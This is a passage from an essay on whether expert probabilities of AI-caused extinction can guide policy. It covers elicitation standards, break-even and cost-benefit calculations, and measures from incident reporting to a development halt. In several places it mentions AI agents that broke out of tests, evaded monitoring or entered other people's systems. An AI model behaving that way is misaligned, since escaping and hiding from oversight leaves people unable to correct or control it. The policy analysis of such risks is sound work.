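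Fifty years later, President Obama received several estimates of the chance that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Pakistan. The CIA's deputy director said 60%, while some analysts said 40%, according to KUNC's *In Facing National Security Dilemmas, CIA Puts Probabilities Into Words* (2014). Obama afterwards called it "a 55-45 situation". The decision was still difficult, but he could see from the numbers that his advisers disagreed. He might not have noticed if they had all written "probably" or "a fair chance".

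### Do numbers create false precision?

Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, ran survey experiments on national security professionals. Those who received probabilities as numbers were less willing to support risky actions than those who received words, and more interested in gathering further information. This is close to the opposite of what people who object to numbers often fear, which is that officials will trust the numbers too much and act rashly.

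In the same experiments, professionals who had to estimate probabilities themselves became more overconfident when they gave numbers, and the effect was largest among those who were worst at the task. Numbers may therefore help a senator who is listening to testimony but make the witness too certain. Training could reduce this overconfidence. Friedman (2025), in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, tested 1,894 national security officials and found that two minutes of training significantly improved their judgments of uncertainty.

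Small differences between geopolitical forecasters' probabilities can contain real information, despite the complaint that nobody can tell 10% from 15% on such questions. Friedman, Baker and colleagues rounded 888,328 geopolitical forecasts to the nearest category on verbal probability scales, including the one intelligence analysts are supposed to use. The rounded forecasts were consistently less accurate. This result applies to questions whose outcomes became known during the study. Nobody can run the same test on forecasts of extinction, where the extra detail may well be meaningless.

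The Reactor Safety Study did convey false precision. The narrow range around its estimate and the confident tone of its summary misled people. Lewis's group recommended that where data are very poor, analysts should give upper and lower bounds instead of a single number, provided the bounds are narrow enough to be useful. Hinton's range of 1% to 99% for an AI takeover is too wide to meet that condition.

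These experiments mostly concern events of moderate probability. For very small risks, asking for a percentage rather than "1 in X" may change the answer, as it seems to have done in the test on college graduates. An official could therefore ask the question both ways.

### Working standards for asking experts

Several people have tried to turn this experience into rules. Roger Cooke, who devised the method of weighting experts by their performance, proposed a set of principles in 1991. Granger Morgan, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon, set out his in *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (2014). He had been one of the six outside reviewers of the EPA's particle study (Mansfield and Patil, *Peer Review of Expert Elicitation*, 2006). The European Food Safety Authority, which often has to judge risks to food with little data, published its *Guidance on Expert Knowledge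 Elicitation in Food and Feed Safety Risk Assessment* in 2014. The three sets of rules differ on details but agree on most of the basics.

EFSA's process starts by defining the quantity to be estimated. Decision analysts check a definition by asking whether a person who knew the whole future could answer the question without asking what it means. This check rules out "Will AI go badly?" but allows "Will fewer than 5,000 people be alive at the end of 2100?", although deciding whether AI was the cause could still be difficult.

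An expert panel should cover the range of serious opinion in the field. Peer nomination, as in the particle study, makes it harder for the sponsor to pick people who will give a convenient answer. Under Cooke's principle of fairness, organizers also shouldn't judge the experts before seeing how they perform.

**Correcting for overconfidence.** EFSA warns that experts' unaided judgments are often biased, especially about how uncertain they should be. A common remedy is to ask for the highest and lowest plausible values before the middle one, since people who start from a best guess tend to stay too close to it. The interviewer then asks the expert to imagine that the true value fell outside the range and to explain how. If the expert can easily explain it, the range is too narrow.

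Officials should record experts' reasons along with their probabilities. The EPA's interviewers spent much of the day on reasons, and an expert who changed an answer had to explain the change. Written reasons let an official see which studies or assumptions a probability depends on, and how it should change if one of them turns out to be wrong.

William Sutherland and Mark Burgman argue in the University of Cambridge's *Experts Only* that policymakers treat expert estimates as data and should therefore check them just as strictly. The seed questions in Cooke's method provide such a check by testing experts on known answers. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) report that the method was a key aid to decisions during the long volcanic eruption that began in 1995 on the Caribbean island of Montserrat.

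Cooke wanted others to be able to reproduce every step from the experts' answers to the result, which requires publishing the individual answers. The particle study named its twelve experts and printed each one's answers under a letter from A to L, so readers could see the doubter's 35% without knowing who gave it. This anonymity protects experts from pressure by employers or colleagues, which would matter at least as much in AI.

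EFSA's guide offers a choice of three procedures: Cooke's method, a Delphi survey, and a workshop method called SHELF, in which experts first judge alone and then discuss their answers as a group. Morgan is more cautious about combining experts' opinions and considers when it makes sense to do so at all.

Morgan also writes that officials should turn to elicitation only when the best available research still leaves them without enough knowledge to make a timely decision, and not as a cheap replacement for research. He adds that on some topics no expert knows enough to make an informed prediction.

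### Where the comparison with AI fails

Extinction from AI may be harder for experts to estimate than the health effects of fine particles. The experts on fine particles had studies that followed large numbers of people for years in cities with cleaner and dirtier air. They all relied on the same few studies and disagreed mostly about how far to trust them, and their middle estimates differed by a factor of about two. In the 2023 adversarial collaboration on AI risk, the two camps' estimates were still more than a hundredfold apart at the end.

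Like people estimating p(doom), Rasmussen's team had to judge the chance of something they had never seen, in their case a core melt at a commercial plant. But they knew how often pumps and valves fail, and they used personal probabilities only to fill gaps in the data. A p(doom) is a personal probability for the whole chain of events. Joseph Carlsmith's six-step estimate is closer to a fault tree, but every one of his inputs was also a judgment. By the standard of Lewis's group, nearly all of those inputs would call for extra caution, as the bursting reactor vessel did.

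AI also changes faster than reactor technology. Lewis's group criticized the reactor study for examining two reactors in detail and extending the results to 98 others without allowing for the extra uncertainty. Those reactors used the same two basic designs, but someone estimating the risk from superintelligence must extrapolate from today's models to systems that nobody has built yet and that other AI systems may design.

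In the older cases, people could correct the estimates after accidents, but nobody would be left to do so after extinction. After Three Mile Island, the NRC could see which parts of the study had been useful. At NASA, the loss of a second shuttle in 2003 killed seven astronauts and left no doubt about who had been right.

The standards could still improve estimates of the earlier steps towards a catastrophe. Companies and outside investigators now have records of AI agents that broke out of tests, evaded monitoring or entered other people's systems. Interviewers could first test experts on incidents they haven't read about, then ask how often such incidents will happen next year and how long companies will take to notice them, and compare the forecasts with the results a year later. No such records exist for the steps between an escaped agent and the death of everyone, so experts would have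 to rely on theory and on analogies whose relevance is disputed.

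## What action can an uncertain probability justify?

Congress may have to vote on AI rules long before anyone has records that could settle who is right about extinction. The usual method for choosing under uncertainty is to pick the option with the highest expected value, which is the sum of the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability. This method can justify spending a lot of money on a small probability when the possible loss is as large as extinction. But it also requires estimating how much a measure would reduce the risk, and public debate rarely mentions that estimate.

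### A measure that costs $50 billion

US agencies already put a dollar value on preventing a death, based on what people are willing to pay to avoid small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,420 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $14.2 million to prevent one death on average. The Department of Transportation currently uses that figure in its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), and updates it for inflation and incomes. The health department's central figure is $14.1 million, with a range of $6.6 million to $21.5 million (Kearsley 2026, *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026*).

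About 342 million people live in the United States, according to OPB's *Trump’s immigration crackdown led to drop in US growth rate last year* (2026). At $14.2 million each, the loss if AI killed all of them would be about $4.9 quadrillion. The expected benefit of a safety measure is then

benefit = p × share of the risk removed × loss

Suppose a measure would remove one-hundredth of the risk. If the risk is 1%, the measure is worth about $486 billion. If the risk is 0.01%, it is worth $4.9 billion. At a cost of $50 billion, it would be a bargain in the first case and a waste in the second. The break-even probability, at which the benefit equals the cost, is

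$50 billion / (0.01 × $4.9 quadrillion) ≈ 0.10%

The superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3% from the 2022 tournament are both above 0.10%, so on these assumptions an official could approve the measure without deciding which group to believe.

The assumption that the measure removes one-hundredth of the risk matters just as much as p(doom), and p(doom) contains no information about it.

| Share of the risk removed | Break-even probability at a cost of $50 billion |
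|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 0.10% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% |
| 0.01% | 10% |

By comparison, the break-even probability varies only from 0.07% to 0.22% across the health department's full range for the value of a life. Two senators who both accept Evan Hubinger's "more than 10%" could reasonably vote differently on a licensing law if one thinks it would work and the other thinks companies would easily get around it.

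A measure could also increase the risk, for example by moving research to less careful developers. Suppose an official sees a 60% chance that a measure removes 1% of the risk and a 40% chance that it adds the same amount. The expected reduction falls to 0.2% of the risk, and the break-even probability rises to about 0.5%. If she thinks the measure is more likely to add risk than remove it, there is no break-even probability, and a higher p(doom) gives her more reason to vote against it.

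The calculation does not require anyone to pay for the full loss of $4.9 quadrillion, which sounds absurd because it is roughly 150 times what the country produces in a year. Removing one-hundredth of a 1% risk lowers each person's chance of dying by 1 in 10,000, the kind of small change the value of a statistical life was designed for. Each resident would pay about $146 for a reduction in risk worth $1,420 to them.

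Probabilities can inform AI policy even without a baseline in which nobody works on safety, because an official only has to compare one policy with another. A reader of *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, concluded that probabilities are useless for AI policy because no such baseline exists. The reader argued that climate economists can compare a policy with a world in which nobody tries to cut emissions, whereas AI companies make their systems more controllable anyway in order to sell them.

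### What federal agencies do without a probability

Federal agencies that write costly rules follow the instructions in Circular A-4, issued by the Office of Management and Budget. The Biden administration rewrote the circular in 2023, but an executive order (White House, 2025) restored the 2003 version, which Kearsley still listed as the governing guidance in March 2026. The circular binds agencies but not Congress, so if Congress created an AI regulator, the circular would matter mostly for the rules that regulator wrote.

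Under the 2003 circular, agencies should describe the main uncertainties in an analysis and test how the result changes with different assumptions. For rules with effects of $1 billion a year or more, they should present a formal analysis with probabilities, which they may base on expert judgment. If the science is too uncertain to estimate probabilities, they can describe several plausible scenarios without saying how likely each is.

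When an agency can't put a number on an important benefit, the circular recommends break-even analysis, which calculates how small the benefit could be and still justify the rule's cost. Legal Planet's *Unquantified Benefits* (2022) explains that weighing numbers against things nobody can measure is ultimately a judgment for the president and presidential appointees, but that analysts can use this method to make the judgment easier.

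Break-even analysis is useful in counterterrorism, where nobody can reliably estimate the probability of an attack. John Mueller and Mark Stewart calculated in 2011 how many attacks the extra US spending on domestic security since 2001 would have to prevent to be worth its cost. For attacks like the failed car bombing in Times Square, it would have to prevent 1,667 a year, or more than four a day. Readers can see that this is implausible without a forecast. The method is less helpful for AI, because few people have any sense of whether a 0.10% chance of extinction is plausible.

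It is also a poor substitute for an estimate that an agency could make. Milford (2026), a member of Colorado's Air Quality Control Commission, argues that the Environmental Protection Agency has learned to estimate the benefits of pollution control as transparently as the costs. The agency therefore has less excuse than an AI regulator would for leaving those benefits out.

Under the 2003 circular, agencies should also focus on effects on US citizens and residents and report effects abroad separately, which is why the $50 billion example leaves out most of humanity. They should discount future benefits at both 3% and 7% a year. If the catastrophe would come in fifty years, discounting raises the break-even probability from 0.10% to 0.45% at the lower rate and to 3.0% at the higher one. The superforecasters' 0.38% is below break-even at both rates, and the AI experts' 3% is about equal to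 it at the higher rate. For effects on future generations, agencies may also show results at a rate below 3%.

### Choosing between 0.01% and 10%

Calculating an expected value requires a single probability. Some decision theorists think an official who can't justify one should use a different rule. This situation is often called deep uncertainty, which means people don't know, or can't agree on, how likely the outcomes are.

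The table uses invented inputs to compare three options under a very low and a fairly high estimate of the risk. Licensing costs $50 billion and removes 1% of the risk. A ten-year halt to development removes half the risk but costs $17 trillion. Of that, $3 trillion is lost output, and the rest is the value placed on the lives of a million Americans who die because medical advances come later. The results are expected losses in trillions of dollars, including the cost of the measure.

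| Option | If the risk is 0.01% | If the risk is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| No new rule | 0.49 | 486 |
| Licensing | 0.53 | 481 |
| Halt | 17.2 | 260 |

An official who averages the two estimates, weighting each by its chance of being right, should choose the halt if she gives the higher one more than about a 7% chance. Because this threshold is low, people who take a high p(doom) even slightly seriously can end up supporting drastic measures.

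Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler (1989) described a rule for people who can give only a range of probabilities. A person using it works out each option's expected result for every probability in the range, then chooses the option whose worst expected result is least bad. In this case, that option is again the halt. The rule's weakness is that only the most alarming estimate affects the choice, so whoever decides which estimates are credible enough to include also decides the policy.

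Under maximin, an official ignores probabilities and chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The rule doesn't favor the halt in this example, though people often associate it with extreme caution. The halt removes only half the risk, so everyone could still die under all three options. If the worst outcomes are equally bad, the official might as well choose the cheapest option, which is to do nothing. Maximin supports a halt only if the halt would make extinction impossible.

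Cass Sunstein, who ran the White House office that reviews regulations under President Obama, examined this rule in *Maximin* (2020). He thinks it is generally a terrible idea for regulators because it would make people worse off. He makes an exception when nobody can assign probabilities and the worst outcome is catastrophic. Even then, he sees a problem if removing the danger costs a great deal or means giving up very large gains. A new technology may also offer a small or unknown chance of a "miracle", the opposite of a worst case.

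Sunstein criticized strong versions of the precautionary principle, which forbid anything that might cause serious harm. Regulation can cause serious harm too, so such a principle forbids every option, including doing nothing. A halt might prevent extinction, but it might also delay a cure for cancer or let a less careful country build superintelligence first. Precaution is a clearer guide when one harm is far worse than the others and the evidence for it is at least as strong as the evidence for the others.

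**Looking for robust options.** Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the RAND Corporation proposed in 2003 that planners test each option against many possible futures, look for options that do reasonably well in most of them, and study where those fail. In the table, doing nothing and licensing both fail badly if the risk is 10%, and the halt wastes about $17 trillion if the risk is 0.01%. A planner would therefore try to design a fourth option, such as a licensing law that lets the government order a halt if certain evidence appears.

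Narayanan and Kapoor also want policies that suit a range of estimates, but they add that these should be helpful on balance "even if the risk is negligible". Under this condition, a policy can be ruled out on the most optimistic estimate alone, just as it can on the most pessimistic under Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule. One of the essay's readers asked whether the policies shouldn't also be helpful if the risk is high.

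### Tiny probabilities and enormous losses

The $50 billion example counts only Americans alive today. Some people think extinction would be far worse than this count implies because it would also prevent every future life. The philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated in 2013 that at least 10¹⁶ people could live on Earth if it stays habitable for another billion years. If each of those lives is also worth $14.2 million, with no discounting, the break-even probability falls from 0.10% to about one in 28 billion.

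Narayanan and Kapoor compare acting on a tiny chance of extinction to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal hell outweighs any earthly sacrifice. Nobody can rule out such a small chance of extinction, whether from AI or an alien invasion, so by this reasoning extinction risk would always be everyone's top priority, however weak the evidence. Officials who followed it would also be afraid to do anything, since almost any law could raise the risk by one part in a billion.

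One reply is that the published estimates for AI aren't tiny. The superforecasters' 0.38% is about 1 in 260. A US resident has roughly a 1-in-9,000 chance of dying in a road accident in a given year, and road safety policy isn't dismissed as Pascal's wager. Narayanan and Kapoor partly accept this. They write that even a 1% risk to billions of living people would imply drastic policies, so it matters a great deal to them that, in their view, the estimates have no sound basis.

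Counting only living people also keeps the results reasonable when the probability is tiny. If the risk is one in a million, removing one-hundredth of it is worth about $49 million to the United States. An official who put the risk that low could support a small reporting office and reject almost everything else.

Others propose ignoring any probability below some threshold. This can miss a large risk made up of many small ones. If officials ignore everything below 1 in 10,000, a company could deploy 100 systems that each carry a 1-in-20,000 chance of catastrophe. Officials would ignore each one, even though together they would create a risk of about 0.5%.

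Setting a limit on how bad any outcome can be judged also has drawbacks. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas (2024) showed that every theory of how to value risky options has at least one of three unpleasant features: it recommends giving up something certain for an arbitrarily small chance of an enormous gain, it permits passing up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk, or it allows A to be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. Philosophers are therefore unlikely to find a rule that gives sensible answers in every case.

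The most useful reply for an official is that far-fetched possibilities often come in opposing pairs. An AI law might prevent extinction in some way nobody has thought of, or it might cause it. If no evidence favors either possibility, the two roughly cancel out, leaving the risks for which there is some evidence. This reasoning removes an alien invasion from the calculation but not AI, because AI agents have already escaped from tests and evaded monitoring. People disagree about how much those incidents reveal about the risk of extinction.

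### Reasons the public can examine

Even if the arithmetic were perfect, Narayanan and Kapoor would still object that a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom on the basis of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject." A policymaker who acts on a forecaster's probability must be able to explain it to the public, and needs the forecaster to supply that explanation. They think this matters most when a policy imposes large and uneven burdens. Their example is a ban on releasing open AI models, which anyone can download and modify. People who would lose those models could fairly ask why they should give them up for a speculative risk.

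They also place the burden of proof on the people who want to restrict freedom. Their list of reasons why forecasts may be biased mostly omits reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk. They find those reasons less persuasive, but mainly consider them irrelevant, because the people who want restrictions rely on high estimates. They would want to examine low estimates just as closely if someone used them to demand restrictions.

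This asymmetry makes sense as a rule about the burden of proof, but it is a poor way to form a belief. A judge can require the prosecution to prove its case and still think the defendant is probably guilty. Similarly, an official may decide the evidence is too weak to justify a ban, but she shouldn't conclude that the risk is low if she has looked only for errors that make estimates too high.

Uncertainty is also a reason to be less confident that inaction is safe. The reader who asked about high-risk worlds raised this point against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that restrictions would backfire, which is no more certain than the forecasts they reject.

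The principle that people must be able to examine the reasons for coercion also leaves open who is coercing whom. A company that builds a system with some chance of killing everyone imposes that risk on people who never agreed to it, and those people can reasonably ask for an explanation too. Governments assign the burden of proof differently for different products. In the United States, a company can sell a new chair without government approval, but since 1962 a drug company has had to show that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it.

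Drug companies can meet their burden of proof by running trials, but nobody yet has an accepted way to show that a superintelligence would be safe. A law that required such proof would therefore be a ban in practice, at least for now. Much of the disagreement is about whether companies will develop a reliable test within a few years. Someone who thinks they will can see the requirement as ordinary licensing, but someone who doubts it has to defend the requirement as a ban.

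The argument from legitimacy is strongest against a law justified mainly by a probability estimate. A law that requires companies to report escaped agents can be justified by past incidents, whose records citizens can check. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasts can play a larger role when less is at stake. For example, they would use forecasts of AI's economic effects to prepare for job losses, where they think it matters less that every reasonable person accepts the justification.

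### Reporting confidence beside the probability

Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser argue in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making* (2018) that two estimates with the same probability can call for different decisions. They recommend that analysts report their confidence along with the probability, and they divide confidence into three parts: how reliable the evidence is, how much reasonable people's opinions differ, and how much the estimate is likely to change with new information. In one of their experiments, each part separately affected how national security professionals judged a high-stakes decision.

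Narayanan and Kapoor think that forecasts of extinction from AI rest on weak evidence and that opinions about the risk vary widely. They don't assess how much the forecasts would change with new information, the factor that matters most for deciding when to act.

Suppose an official thinks there is a 90% chance that the right estimate is 0.01% and a 10% chance that it is 10%. Her probability is then

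0.9 × 0.01% + 0.1 × 10% ≈ 1%

If she has to choose today, she should treat this exactly like a 1% risk that everyone agrees on. With the invented figures from the earlier table, the halt would have an expected benefit of $24.5 trillion and cost $17 trillion, for a net gain of $7.5 trillion. But if she could first find out which estimate is right, she would order the halt only in the dangerous case. Her expected cost would fall to $1.7 trillion and her net gain would rise to about $22.6 trillion, so finding out first would be worth about $15 trillion.

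Waiting also reduces the halt's expected benefit, by about $2.5 trillion a year if the 10% risk is spread evenly over ten years. The official could then justify waiting almost six years for a definite answer. She could justify only a much shorter wait if the answer would be vague, or if most of the danger would arrive suddenly with superintelligence, as Hubinger expects.

There is little reason to wait for new information if it is unlikely to change anyone's estimate. In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, answering one of the best questions researchers could find for the next few years was expected to close only about 5% of the gap between the two camps. Weak evidence is therefore not always a reason to delay, because the evidence may be just as weak when an official decides later.

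Some researchers would rather give no probability than give one without saying how confident they are in it. *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* quotes the AI safety researcher Neel Nanda, who declined to give an interviewer his p(doom) because he wasn't very confident in it. Nanda added that the habit of asking people for quick estimates makes the numbers seem more important than they are.

### Asking for a policy instead of a number

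Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned of extinction from AI for many years, doesn't like p(doom) either. He complains that people trade their numbers like star signs, and that two people with the same number may expect completely different outcomes. He would rather ask people for the "minimum necessary and sufficient policy" they think would prevent extinction. If someone wants a probability, he thinks it should depend on what people do.

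The answers can be much more informative than a number. One commenter on the post thinks superintelligence is impossible to control and that the right policy depends on how hard it is to build. If it needs far more computing power than today's best models, the commenter's minimum policy is a permanent worldwide halt, enforced by a treaty between China and the United States. If someone could build it by adapting existing models for less than $50 million, perhaps no policy would be enough. A senator who heard this would know that the commenter's case for a treaty depends on computing costs and could ask engineers about them.

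Other commenters found the question badly designed because it doesn't specify who would carry out the policy. A law that Congress could pass is very different from an agreement among all governments. Several measures might also be sufficient together even if none is sufficient alone. The word "prevent" is unclear too, because it could mean leaving a 10% risk or a 0.1% risk. One commenter suggested aiming for a risk no higher than that of nuclear war. Another compared the question to asking in 1920 for the minimum policy that would stop Germany from invading France within fifty years, when it would have been more useful to ask which policies would best support peace.

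These objections are mostly right about the wording. The question leads people to look for one dramatic solution and makes a measure that removes a tenth of the risk look like a failure. An official can avoid both problems by asking each expert for a probability under several specific policies. Imagine two researchers who both put the risk at 10% without new laws. One thinks a US halt would lower it to 2%, while the other thinks it would only fall to 9.8% because other countries would continue. They have the same p(doom), but the first expects the halt to remove 80% of the risk and the second expects it to remove 2%. The official needs these estimates to calculate the halt's expected value.

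### From incident reports to a halt

The same calculation can be run in reverse to show how much a measure would have to achieve to justify its cost. The costs below are again invented, though their order is plausible.

| Measure | Assumed cost | Share of the risk it must remove if the risk is 0.1% | Share it must remove if the risk is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | $100 million | 0.002% | 0.00002% |
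| Outside audits | $1 billion | 0.02% | 0.0002% |
| Licensing | $50 billion | 1% | 0.01% |
| Ten-year halt | $17 trillion | more than all of it | 3.5% |

Incident reporting would require companies to tell the government when, for example, an AI agent breaks out of a test. It would be worth its cost even if it had little effect, so p(doom) hardly matters to the decision. The reports would also help officials deal with fraud and hacking, and Congress could easily repeal the requirement if it proved useless. But the reports would reduce risk only if somebody read them and had the power to act.

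Outside audits cost more and could expose trade secrets, but they can give officials information that companies wouldn't choose to report. METR's work at Anthropic is an example, although Anthropic had agreed to the terms and could remove evidence. A legal requirement could give auditors firmer rights. If officials put off a more drastic step until they know more, audits and incident reports are also the measures most likely to provide the information they are waiting for.

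Licensing lets the government stop a company from deploying a system before anything has gone wrong. The Sanders–Casar bill would require federal approval of this kind for advanced systems. An official needs some reason to think the licensing agency could tell dangerous systems from safe ones, since otherwise licensing would burden companies without improving safety. Licensing is also harder to undo than it looks. Established companies may come to like a rule that keeps out competitors, and repealing the law wouldn't bring back firms that gave up in the meantime.

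Delaying a restriction can have irreversible effects. Congress could lift a ban on open models next year, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. An official who is unsure about a particular model therefore has some reason to restrict its release first and reconsider later, even if she thinks the restriction will probably prove unnecessary.

A halt is the only measure in the table whose justification depends on which credible estimate of p(doom) is used. At a risk of 0.1%, it could never be worth $17 trillion, and at 1% it would have to remove 35% of the risk to be worth that much. Congress could end a halt with a single vote, but it could not undo the deaths of people who had died waiting for better medicine. A halt's effect depends heavily on other countries. If it removes half the risk, its break-even probability is 0.7%. If China continues AI development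 and the halt removes only 3% of the risk, the break-even probability is about 12%, which is higher than Hubinger's lower bound of 10%.
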